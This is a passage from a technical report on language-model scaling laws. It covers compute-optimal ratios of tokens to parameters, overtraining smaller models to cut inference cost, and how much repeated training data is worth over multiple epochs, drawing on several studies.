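With more experts, the optimal model has fewer active parameters and trains on more text, though this effect shrinks as the compute budget grows. In the column for ordinary models, the ratio is about 5 tokens per parameter. That is a quarter of Hoffmann's ratio for the same broad type of model, so the difference must come from the data, the training recipe or the way the two teams counted and fitted.

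Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found that sparse models need more text. They compared ordinary models with mixtures that used 4 of 64 experts for each token, plus one that was always active. At 10²¹ operations, their fits gave an optimum of 63 billion tokens for the ordinary model and 104 billion for the mixture. The exponents for model size were 0.54 and 0.51, both fairly close to the 0.5 at which model size and data grow in proportion.

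There may be no single best ratio for sparse models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that at a fixed budget the predicted loss kept falling as they made models sparser, up to the limit of their data, where 98.5% of the parameters were inactive for each token. Hardware limited the sparsity in practice. Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so a real cluster completes less useful computation in the same number of days.

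The best ratio of tokens to parameters also differs for less common architectures. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a higher best ratio for Transformers, the standard architecture, than for xLSTM, whose computation grows only linearly with text length. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers models whose units communicate in pulses, loosely like nerve cells. At 10²⁰ operations, the predicted optimum was 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter.

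Some of the spread also comes from how researchers choose their runs. Suppose a team trains every model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter. The size term and the data term then shrink together, and if α and β are nearly equal, the fit can't separate their contributions to the loss. It may predict other runs at that ratio very well and still be badly wrong about the best split between model size and data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for whether a set of runs covers a wide enough range of ratios. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, mostly by a modest margin. Hoffmann's design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

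Proportional growth may itself be only approximate. Hoffmann's formula treats the effects of size and data as separate, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models gain more from extra text. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

The condition for the best split keeps the same form, because whatever minimises the sum in brackets also minimises the loss. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, and the best ratio changes with them. On Farseer, a set of 404 runs by another team, Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio fell by about 28% for every tenfold increase in compute. On their own 134 runs, the new formula implies a ratio that rises. *Neural Scaling Universality* treats the same Farseer runs as support for growing tokens and parameters in exact proportion. A drift of about 28% per tenfold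 increase is small within the range of an experiment, but it could change the best number of tokens several-fold at the largest budgets.

### Training past the optimum on purpose

Compute-optimal training ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token that a finished model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter. If the model will process D_use tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

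6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use.

Both terms grow with N, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) extended Hoffmann's analysis to account for this and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the rule implies.

Under Muennighoff's formula for C4, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.37 trillion tokens is optimal for Gopher's compute budget. A model half that size can reach the same loss with about 3.4 trillion tokens, which is two and a half times as much text and 98 tokens per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 25% more compute, but it then needs half as much compute to process each token in use. Its total compute is therefore lower once it has processed more than about 2 trillion tokens in use, equivalent to a billion requests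 of 2,000 tokens each.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to check their analysis, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality was still improving at that ratio. They also found that formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ones. The 3.4 trillion tokens in the example are well within the range they tested, but the estimate may still be somewhat low.

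The case for small models is stronger when a model makes several attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute for these attempts in the budget and measures success by the chance that at least one is right. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Under these conditions, the best model was substantially smaller than Hoffmann's rule gives and was trained on far more tokens per parameter.

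Developers already train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, on 1 trillion tokens. It has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion of them for each token, so it was trained on about 1,180 tokens per active parameter, or 57 per parameter in total. For comparison, they trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, on the same text. It had 6.1 billion parameters, which gives 164 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which would be enough for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

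## Where does the rule assume that every token is new?

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that every token was new both when they measured the loss and when they derived the data term of their formula. Both steps are sound for a single pass over the text but fail once a run begins a second. After repeating their analysis on C4 and GitHub code, they wrote that the results don't depend on the data set "as long as one does not train for more than one epoch", and they left longer runs to future work.

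### Why training loss stops being a fair test

The rule is meant to minimise loss on new text, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps. They explain in a footnote that training loss was an unbiased estimate of test loss because each run used fewer tokens than the corpus contained.

During the first pass over the data, the training loss estimates the loss on unseen text, because training measures the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the parameters. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) likewise notes that in a one-epoch run, the average loss over the last few batches is so close to the test loss that checking on separate text isn't crucial.

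By the second pass over the data, training on each batch has already made the exact tokens in that batch more probable. Some of that improvement comes from general patterns that also help with new text. The rest is memorisation, which lowers the loss only on those passages. Training loss then drops below held-out loss and no longer estimates it.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared models of the same size that processed the same total number of tokens but had different amounts of unique text. The models with the least unique text had the lowest training loss and the highest held-out loss. Choosing between these models by training loss would have selected the worst one, so the researchers used held-out loss throughout.

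The harm from repetition is the difference in held-out loss between a run on repeated text and one on fresh text. The gap between training and held-out loss isn't a good measure of it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on subsets of their data of various sizes. Held-out loss usually followed the curve of a run with unrestricted data for some time before the two diverged. The gap between training and held-out loss greatly overstated the overfitting, because some of the gap came from training loss falling unusually low.

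### One symbol for two quantities

In a single pass, the D in the data term, B/D^β, measures both the size of the text sample and the length of training. With R epochs over U unique tokens, the model trains on R × U tokens, but the sample still contains only U.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the term for data points "that we can only see once". They distinguished three models of the same size:

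- the best possible predictor of language in general
- the best fit to the D tokens in the sample
- the model that a single pass over the sample actually produces.

The data term is the difference in loss between the first and the last. More passes bring the model closer to the best fit to the sample, but that fit isn't the best predictor of language, so extra steps can't remove the loss that comes from having too little text.

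The formula measures data only by D, the total number of training tokens, so it gives the same loss for 100 billion new tokens as for 25 billion tokens repeated over four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it unchanged on 182 runs of 1 to 500 epochs, and it accounted for only 14% of the variation in loss. That is a severe test, since few developers would repeat their text hundreds of times. However, Lovelace and colleagues trained for at most 16 epochs and also found that a formula fitted to one-epoch runs underestimated the loss of longer runs, by a margin that grew with each repeat.

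### The repeated text in Chinchilla's own training

Chinchilla itself didn't see only new tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list how often its run of 1.4 trillion tokens went over each part of the training data:

| Part of the data | Share of training tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 45% | 1.24 |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 |
| C4 (web pages) | 10% | 0.77 |
| News | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub (code) | 4% | 0.13 |
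| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 |

These figures imply that about 130 billion tokens, 9% of the total, were repeats. Nearly all came from a second pass over web pages. The full collection holds more than 2 trillion tokens, so the repeats resulted from the chosen mixture, not a shortage of text.

The smaller runs in the scaling analysis used the same mixture. At those proportions, a run starts to repeat Wikipedia after about 410 billion tokens and MassiveWeb after 1.1 trillion. The longest scaling runs, at 500 billion tokens, would have repeated about a fifth of Wikipedia and nothing else, so repetition can hardly have affected the fitted constants. Repetition may have made Chinchilla slightly worse than a run on entirely new text, and so slightly reduced its lead over Gopher.

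### The advice to train for one epoch

A few years earlier, repeating training data was normal. Komatsuzaki listed 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, another early language model. Komatsuzaki recommended instead collecting enough text to use each passage once, dropping the techniques that limit memorisation, and then adjusting the model's size.

In the main experiment, a model with 45 million parameters trained for 65,000 steps, making either ten passes over 45 million tokens or one pass over 450 million. After 20,000 steps, the one-pass run matched the best loss of the ten-pass run, which made it 3.3 times as fast. With an 18-million-parameter model, the one-pass run was 1.9 times as fast.

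Komatsuzaki also suggested about 5 tokens per parameter, a rough figure from the middle of a range of 1.8 to 11.5 based on three model sizes. Komatsuzaki observed that the best model size grows in proportion to the length of the run, and Hoffmann's team established this proportional growth three years later with far larger models.

The experiment shows that new text is better than repeated text for the same compute, but not that a second pass is useless to a developer who has no new text left. Komatsuzaki assumed that more text was available and considered a shortage too rare to investigate.

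### The problem with a limit on unique text

For a developer who is short of data, Muennighoff and colleagues add a second constraint. They still minimise held-out loss for a given compute C, but with at most U unique tokens.

If the best run needs no more than U tokens, the limit has no effect and Hoffmann's rule applies as before. If it needs more, the developer should use all the unique text before repeating any, assuming that it is all of similar quality. The total is then D = R × U, and the budget becomes

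C = 6 × N × R × U.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) puts the problem in this form.

The compute at which the limit starts to bind follows from the rule for new text. Let k be the best number of tokens per parameter, so that N = D/k. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/k, and so the best number of tokens is

D_opt = √(kC/6).

The limit binds when D_opt reaches U, which happens at

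C_bind = 6U²/k.

For 25 billion unique tokens and the ratio of 19.5 from the C4 formula, this is

C_bind = 6 × (2.5 × 10¹⁰)² / 19.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

The best model at that point has U/k, or about 1.3 billion, parameters. Since U is squared, ten times as much text is enough for a hundred times as much compute:

| Unique tokens | Compute at which the limit binds | Best model size at that point |
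|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 million |
| 25 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 billion |
| 1 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 51 billion |

The first row is a realistic case, since 100 million tokens is roughly what remains of the Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian text in OSCAR, a large web corpus, after filtering, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. One pass over that much text is compute-optimal only for a compute budget less than a hundred-millionth of Gopher's.

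The result depends on k, which varies widely between data sets and training recipes. With 25 billion unique tokens, a k of 5 would raise the limit to 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and a k of 60 would lower it to 6 × 10¹⁹. The formula also works for developers who deliberately train past the optimum, if they replace k with their chosen ratio. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text runs out at about a fifth of the compute needed to exhaust it at 19.5.

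### What the unmodified rule would recommend

Suppose a developer goes past the limit and treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The rule still asks for √(kC/6) tokens. Dividing by U gives the number of epochs:

R = √(C/C_bind).

The model grows by the same factor from its starting size of U/k. For 25 billion unique tokens, the recommended runs are:

| Compute | Epochs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
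| 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 1.3 billion |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 2.3 billion |
| 9.3 × 10²¹ | 7.0 | 8.9 billion |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 55 | 70 billion |

The second row is the example from the start of the report. Muennighoff and colleagues used the budget in the third row to test the rule on 25 billion tokens.

On smaller data sets, the recommended number of epochs rises quickly even at modest compute budgets. Lovelace and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to their own one-epoch runs. For 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, the fitted formula's optimum was a model of 280 million parameters trained for 12 epochs.

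These splits are optimal only if the twelfth pass over a text is as useful as the first. If repeats are worth less, the best split may be a larger model trained for fewer epochs. But a larger model may also get less from its extra parameters when it has so little text to learn from, so it isn't obvious which way the best split would change.

### Kaplan's law for limited text

Two years before Hoffmann's paper, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models trained on limited text. They trained the models on subsets of WebText2, their collection of web pages, and ended each run when its held-out loss stopped falling. To limit memorisation, they used 10% dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the model's internal values at each step.

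Their D stood for the size of the data set, which is U in this report's notation. With that change, the law is

L(N, U) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/U]^α_D,

where α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The parameter count N leaves out embeddings.

With unlimited text, the second term disappears and the loss depends only on model size. With an unlimited model, the first term disappears and the loss settles at (D_c/U)^α_D, a floor set by the amount of text. For 25 billion unique tokens, the law gives:

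| Parameters | Loss with unlimited text | Loss with 25 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.32 | 2.36 |
| 10 billion | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| 100 billion | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.97 |

By this estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters loses little from the shortage of text, while one with 100 billion loses most of the benefit of its size. The last three rows are for models much larger than any in the study, where the largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

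The law also predicts how much unique text a model needs. The penalty for limited text depends on the ratio N^0.74/U, so a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much text to avoid a larger penalty. Kaplan and colleagues treated a rise in loss of 0.02 as negligible, because training the same model from different random starting points changed the loss by about that much. Keeping the penalty below this level takes about

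U ≈ 5,000 × N^0.74

unique tokens. That is 23 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters, or 23 per parameter, and about 7 per parameter for a model with 100 billion.

The evidence for the law is good within the range they tested, but it has some gaps. The law fitted poorly on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where an epoch lasted only 40 steps. They didn't tune dropout for different model and dataset sizes, and warned that better ways of limiting memorisation could change the results.

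Their standard for unlimited text was also imperfect. They used the full WebText2 data set, with 22 billion training tokens, because all but the largest models showed no sign of overfitting on it. But their default run processed 131 billion tokens, about six epochs. Without a larger data set, they couldn't check how much better those models would have been with 131 billion new tokens.

The law doesn't include compute, which is the main difficulty for a developer with a fixed budget. Each run continued until more passes stopped helping, so the law gives the lowest loss that a model can reach on a given text, however much compute that takes. Kaplan and colleagues had a separate rule for dividing compute, but they assumed that a run never reuses data. To choose between a larger model and another epoch, a developer needs a formula that gives the loss for any combination of N, U and R.

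## How much is a repeated token worth?

One way to account for repetition in the loss formula is to replace D with effective data, the amount of new text that would produce the same loss. Suppose a model trained for four epochs on 10 billion tokens reaches the same held-out loss as a model of the same size trained once on 35 billion new tokens. Its effective data is then 35 billion tokens. The last three epochs processed 30 billion tokens and lowered the loss as much as 25 billion new ones would have, so a repeated token was worth 0.83 of a new one on average.

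### The four-epoch result

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. Their equal-compute comparison, which varied only how many of the tokens were unique, covered three model sizes, each compute-optimal for a single epoch:

| Parameters | Total tokens | Unique tokens across eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 1.25 to 55 billion |
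| 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 1.9 to 84 billion |
| 8.7 billion | 178 billion | 4 to 178 billion |

The runs ranged from one epoch to 44. Each smaller data set was a subset of the larger ones, and the text was in a new random order in every epoch.

The first few repeats raised the held-out loss only slightly. When trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, the model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss 0.5% higher than when trained for one epoch on 178 billion. This is the main evidence for the common advice that data repeated for up to four epochs is almost as good as new data.

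The pattern was the same on OSCAR, which is noisier than C4, and on practical tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues tested models with 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, training five models from different random starting points for each amount of unique text. Scores didn't differ significantly up to about four epochs, then began to drop.

A 0.5% rise in loss sounds negligible partly because loss changes so slowly with data. By the formula for C4, limited data accounts for only about 0.16 of this model's loss of 2.19. The formula gives a loss 0.5% higher when the model trains on about 147 billion new tokens instead of 178 billion. On that estimate, the 134 billion repeated tokens were worth about 103 billion new ones, or a little over three quarters of a new token each. Yet the three extra epochs reduced loss by about 89% as much as new text would have. The effect of repeating data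 for four epochs can therefore look much smaller when measured in loss than in tokens.

### The effective-data formula

To cover any number of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Call that fraction δ. The first pass is worth U tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Over R epochs, the effective data is

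D_eff = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1) × U.

This is a geometric series. Adding up the terms after the first gives

D_eff = U + U × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)].

As R grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so all the repeats together can never be worth more than (1 − δ)/δ fresh passes. Call this limit r. When δ is small, it is close to 1/r, and 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/r). The formula then becomes

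D_eff = U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))].

With one epoch, D_eff equals U. With a few epochs, it is close to R × U because the repeated tokens have lost little of their value. As the number of epochs grows very large, it levels off at (1 + r) × U.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the one-epoch constants for C4 and estimated r from the same 182 runs that they had used to test the unmodified formula. The best value was 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 94% of the one before:

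| Epochs | Worth in fresh epochs | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the next repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

After r repeats, or about 16 epochs, the next repeated token is worth 1/e, or 37%, of a fresh one, and the average over all the repeats so far is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" describes r as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, but neither value is half at that point. The value of the next token falls to half after about 11 repeats, and the average falls to half after about 25.

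### How certain is the constant?

The estimate of r depends heavily on the rest of the formula. Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted excess parameters, using a second constant that they fitted to the same runs. When they left that discount out, or used the exact geometric series instead of the exponential approximation, r changed greatly. The last three columns below follow from their fitted constants:

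| Formula fitted to the 182 runs | Variation in loss explained | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for repeated tokens only | 74% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Both discounts, exponential form | 78% | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Both discounts, exact series | 81% | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |

The exact series fits slightly better, but the paper uses the exponential form because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. In all three versions, four epochs are worth about three or four epochs of fresh data. But their ceilings are completely different, so a forecast that relies on dozens of epochs shouldn't depend much on the 16.4 figure.

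They also removed most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters raised the loss, because under the formula the benefit can only level off. They kept most training settings fixed, and they expect that changing some of them would matter. For example, they expect a higher learning rate to make the returns from repetition diminish sooner.

A later refit in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gave another value of r, 31.9, for ordinary language models. At that value, 16 epochs would be worth about 13 fresh ones, and four would still be worth 3.9. The value of a repeat depends on the training method as well as the text. For diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens throughout a passage, r was 513, and repeated text stayed about as good as new text for up to 100 epochs.

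### Measuring the value directly

Chai and Xiong, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided most of these difficulties by estimating the value of repeats from measured losses. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web text from Common Crawl. They trained each size on seven token totals, from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and reached each total in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs.

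They compared each repeated run with two one-epoch runs of the same model size. The first trains on the same U unique tokens, so the difference in loss shows how much it helps to keep training on repeated tokens, which is what matters to a developer who has no more text. The second trains on R × U new tokens. It uses the same compute as the repeated run, so the difference shows how much loss increases when tokens are repeated instead of new. A repeated run can have a much lower loss than the first run and still have a much higher loss than the second.

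To express the benefit in tokens, they found the amount of new text, U_eq, that would give the same loss in one epoch. The average value of a repeated token is

(U_eq − U) / (R × U − U).

A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as new text, and 0 means that they added nothing. In a separate run, for example, a model of 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for one epoch on 50 billion new tokens. Its effective data was 46.2 billion tokens. Subtracting the 25 billion tokens of the first epoch leaves 21.2 billion for the second, so a repeated token was worth 21.2/25, or 0.85, of a new one.

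That example also shows how sensitive the measurement is to small changes in loss. Raising or lowering the loss by 0.002, about the smallest reliably detectable difference, could put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. The curve for new text is so flat at this point that a tiny change in loss corresponds to billions of tokens.

Across the main set of runs, the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new data. Later epochs lost value quickly when there was little text relative to the model's size. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value fell from about 0.9 with two epochs to zero or below with eight, but at 300 it fell only to about 0.65. Model size itself made little difference.

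Chai and Xiong summarised the results by the number of epochs at which repeated tokens average half the value of new ones. It follows approximately

R_half = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

| Total tokens per parameter (D/N) | Measured R_half | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 4.0 to 5.3 | 4.0 to 5.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 to 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 10.0 to 11.8 | 10.6 |

D includes the repeats, so a run of five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter has only 4 unique tokens per parameter. For a developer who knows the amount of unique text, substituting D = R × U into the formula gives

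R_half ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32.

With 5 unique tokens per parameter, the average value falls to half after about six epochs. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal amount for one epoch, this takes between nine and ten epochs.

These numbers are much lower than the 25 or so repeats implied by an r of 15.4. Part of the reason is that a single constant has to average over very different amounts of text per parameter. The two studies agree better about what four epochs cost in loss. Chai and Xiong found that the excess over new data at equal compute was about

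0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N/U.

N includes the embedding parameters here. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an excess of about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the loss.

The penalty formula also explains why the half-value point rises. As unique text per parameter increases, the penalty for repetition falls almost in proportion, while the benefit of using new text instead falls much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.19 in the one-epoch fit. The penalty therefore shrinks relative to the benefit, and a repeated token keeps more of its value.

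### Why more text can tolerate more epochs

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved a similar result for linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of input features. In their main case, each example contains random noise, and training adjusts the weights one example at a time using the best constant learning rate.

Some of the error in the trained weights is left over from their starting values, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. Some comes from individual steps, because each follows a single noisy example and moves the weights slightly off course. A smaller learning rate reduces the error from noise, but the run then needs more steps to shrink the error left over from the starting values. Repeated examples can work almost as well as new ones for those extra steps.

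Noise in a finite sample also makes even the best-fitting weights slightly wrong, and no number of steps can remove this sampling error. It is proportional to 1/U, where U is now the number of distinct examples. With the best learning rate, the other errors after R epochs are proportional to log(RU)/(RU). When R is well below log U, these errors are larger than the sampling error, so training for R epochs is nearly as good as having R times as much data. When R is well above log U, the sampling error dominates and further epochs barely reduce the total error.

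The maximum benefit of repetition therefore grows with log U, so going from a million examples to a billion raises it by only half.

Yan and colleagues also analysed a model closer to language, in which a few features are very common and most are rare. In this case the ceiling grows faster, as a power of U. Repetition helps a language model finish learning the features in its data set, but the model can't learn features that are missing, and a larger data set contains more of the rare ones.

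The logarithm in the main case comes from the constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does for language models, a single pass uses the data more efficiently, so repetition helps less. The ceiling is then at most a constant that depends on the features. Yan and colleagues leave open how the number of useful epochs depends on the amount of data in that case.

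They tested the idea on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, again with a constant learning rate. They trained it for 100 epochs on each of five data sets, from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, and compared the losses with those of a run on 200 billion new tokens. The first few epochs were worth almost as much as new data, and the larger data sets kept that value for longer. At 1 billion unique tokens, effective data fell to 75% of the tokens processed after about 5.2 epochs, compared with about 11 under Muennighoff's formula.

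The fitted line adds at most two epochs for each tenfold increase in text. Since the model stayed the same size, more text also meant more text per parameter, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the ratio matters more. At the same number of tokens per parameter, their largest model had about 16 times as much unique text as their smallest, yet its half-value point was almost the same.

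### An estimate with the opposite trend

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, concluded that repeats lose value as text per parameter grows. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay. They kept Muennighoff's exponential formula but let r vary:

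r = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41), with ln K = 10.93.

Letting r vary improved the fit. When they predicted each run from a fit to all the others, a constant r gave errors about 40% larger. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants imply:

| Parameters | r | Four epochs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 3.7 fresh epochs |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
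| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer epochs for larger models or more text.

The two exponents in their formula are nearly equal, so model size N almost cancels out and r is roughly proportional to U^(−0.42). Ten times as much unique text would cut the ceiling on repeats by about 60%, whatever the size of the model. Yan's theorem shows the reverse, that the useful amount of repetition grows with the number of examples, which Yan calls N. Qin and colleagues cite the theorem but take its N to be model size, so they overlook the conflict.

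Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement mainly to how Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeats. Qin and colleagues fitted a loss formula to all their runs and worked backwards from it to effective data. Where the curve for new text is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the fitted loss substantially changes the inferred effective data. When Chai and Xiong tried the same approach on their own runs, they found no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, but the values they read directly from measured curves rose with it.

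The errors that Qin and colleagues report support this criticism. Their formula's loss predictions are typically off by about 4% for one-epoch runs and 3.5% for repeated ones. Both errors are larger than the effect of repetition in Muennighoff's largest test, where four epochs raised the loss by only 0.5%. The fit is also sensitive to outliers, since removing the 15 worst-fitting runs out of 356 raised the exponent on data from 0.30 to 0.44. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the one-epoch part of the formula carries over into the estimated value of repeated tokens.

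A formula based on effective data also can't describe a repeated run that ends with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. In Chai and Xiong's experiment, 21 of the 80 runs they could check ended this way, and including such runs distorted the whole fit.

The training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues used weight decay of up to 1.6, with stronger settings for heavier repetition, while Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay limits memorisation, so it may help most where unique text is scarcest. That would weaken the rise that Chai and Xiong measured, but neither team tested whether weight decay could reverse it. Their different definitions of tokens per parameter can't explain the disagreement, because the two ratios rise and fall together for a given number of epochs.

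Muennighoff's run with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, provides a rough check on Qin's extrapolation. Using Qin's constants, the four epochs are worth about 2.7 epochs of fresh data, but the measured loss implies about 3.3. This suggests that the extrapolation underestimates the value of repeated tokens, although the two studies used different text and training settings.

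### How far are four epochs nearly free?

The four-epoch rule is more accurate for loss than for the number of new tokens saved. At about 20 total tokens per parameter, training for four epochs gives a loss 0.5% to 1% higher than training on the same amount of new text. The three repeated epochs replace roughly two epochs of new text. For a developer who has run out of text, it matters more that the loss keeps falling. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that, with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the loss was still falling after four epochs at every model size tested.

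The rule is less reliable when the model is large relative to its unique training data. Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 1 billion unique tokens. Over four epochs, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a new one for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. In the second epoch, repeated tokens were worth almost as much as new ones for both models, so two epochs are a safer recommendation than four when there is only about one unique token per parameter.

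The value of a repeated token also depends on the type of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes tests that replaced new text with repeated text from the same field and kept that field's share of the training tokens fixed. Repeating mathematical text did fairly little harm. Showing the model wiki text twice also did little harm, but the harm rose sharply with more repeats.

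Chai and Xiong's disagreement with Qin's team matters most for the large models that developers train today. *Latent Feedback* gives a median of 210 training tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula puts the half-value point at about ten epochs, so four epochs would be worth at least 2.5 fresh ones. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Qin's formula gives only about 1.4. Both figures are extrapolations. Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats only in models with up to 1 billion parameters, and Muennighoff's test of a model with 8.7 billion parameters used only about 20 tokens per parameter.

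## When does repetition make a model worse?

The first few extra epochs on the same text usually lower the held-out loss, but later ones can raise it. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount of text reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16 of 100. The loss then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its one-epoch level.

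### Why the effective-data formula misses the harm

The effective-data formula gives every extra epoch some value, so its predicted loss can only fall or level off. Runs in which repetition raised the loss therefore distort the fit. When Chai and Xiong fitted an effective-data formula to all their runs, the data exponent β was 1.04, compared with 0.19 for one-epoch runs alone, because the fit had to match the steep losses of the worst runs. The fitted formula then predicted 1.79 bits per byte for a one-epoch run whose measured loss was 1.28.

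Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss start rising partway through some runs, including runs of 44 epochs, and their formula badly underestimated the final loss. They left most of these runs out of the fit, arguing that predicting the size of the rise isn't very useful because a developer can stop training or choose a smaller model. They also expected better regularisation (techniques that limit memorisation) to turn the rise into a plateau. In the extreme case, regularisation could amount to removing the excess parameters.

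To stop in time, developers need to predict when the loss will start to rise, and the formula doesn't tell them that. They also have to plan the learning-rate schedule around the length of the run, so they can't stop halfway and get the best result.

The evidence on regularisation is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues tested μP, a method for choosing the learning rate and related settings as models grow, on models trained for one epoch on 100 million tokens. It gave higher losses than their default settings, and models with over 2 billion parameters still did worse than models with 200 million to 1 billion. But μP doesn't set dropout or other explicit regularisation, so this didn't fully test their idea. Chai and Xiong found that changing the optimiser didn't prevent the harm. For a 59-million-parameter model, replacing one pass over 3.2 billion tokens with 32 passes over 100 million raised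 the loss from 1.11 to 1.87 bits per byte with one optimiser and from 1.15 to 1.76 with another. Stronger weight decay reduces the harm, but the loss can still start rising.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a formula that allows for harm by shrinking the exponents α and β as parameters and epochs become excessive. They fitted it to 296 runs, including those where harm occurred. They kept the original formula because the new one greatly underestimated how quickly repeated tokens lose their value.

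### Temporary rises

A rise in loss during a run doesn't always mean that further training is harmful. Galactica's developers stopped training the 120-billion-parameter model of scientific text after 4.25 epochs because its held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar spikes at the start of new epochs in their runs, but the loss soon started falling again. They suggest that Galactica would have improved with more training.

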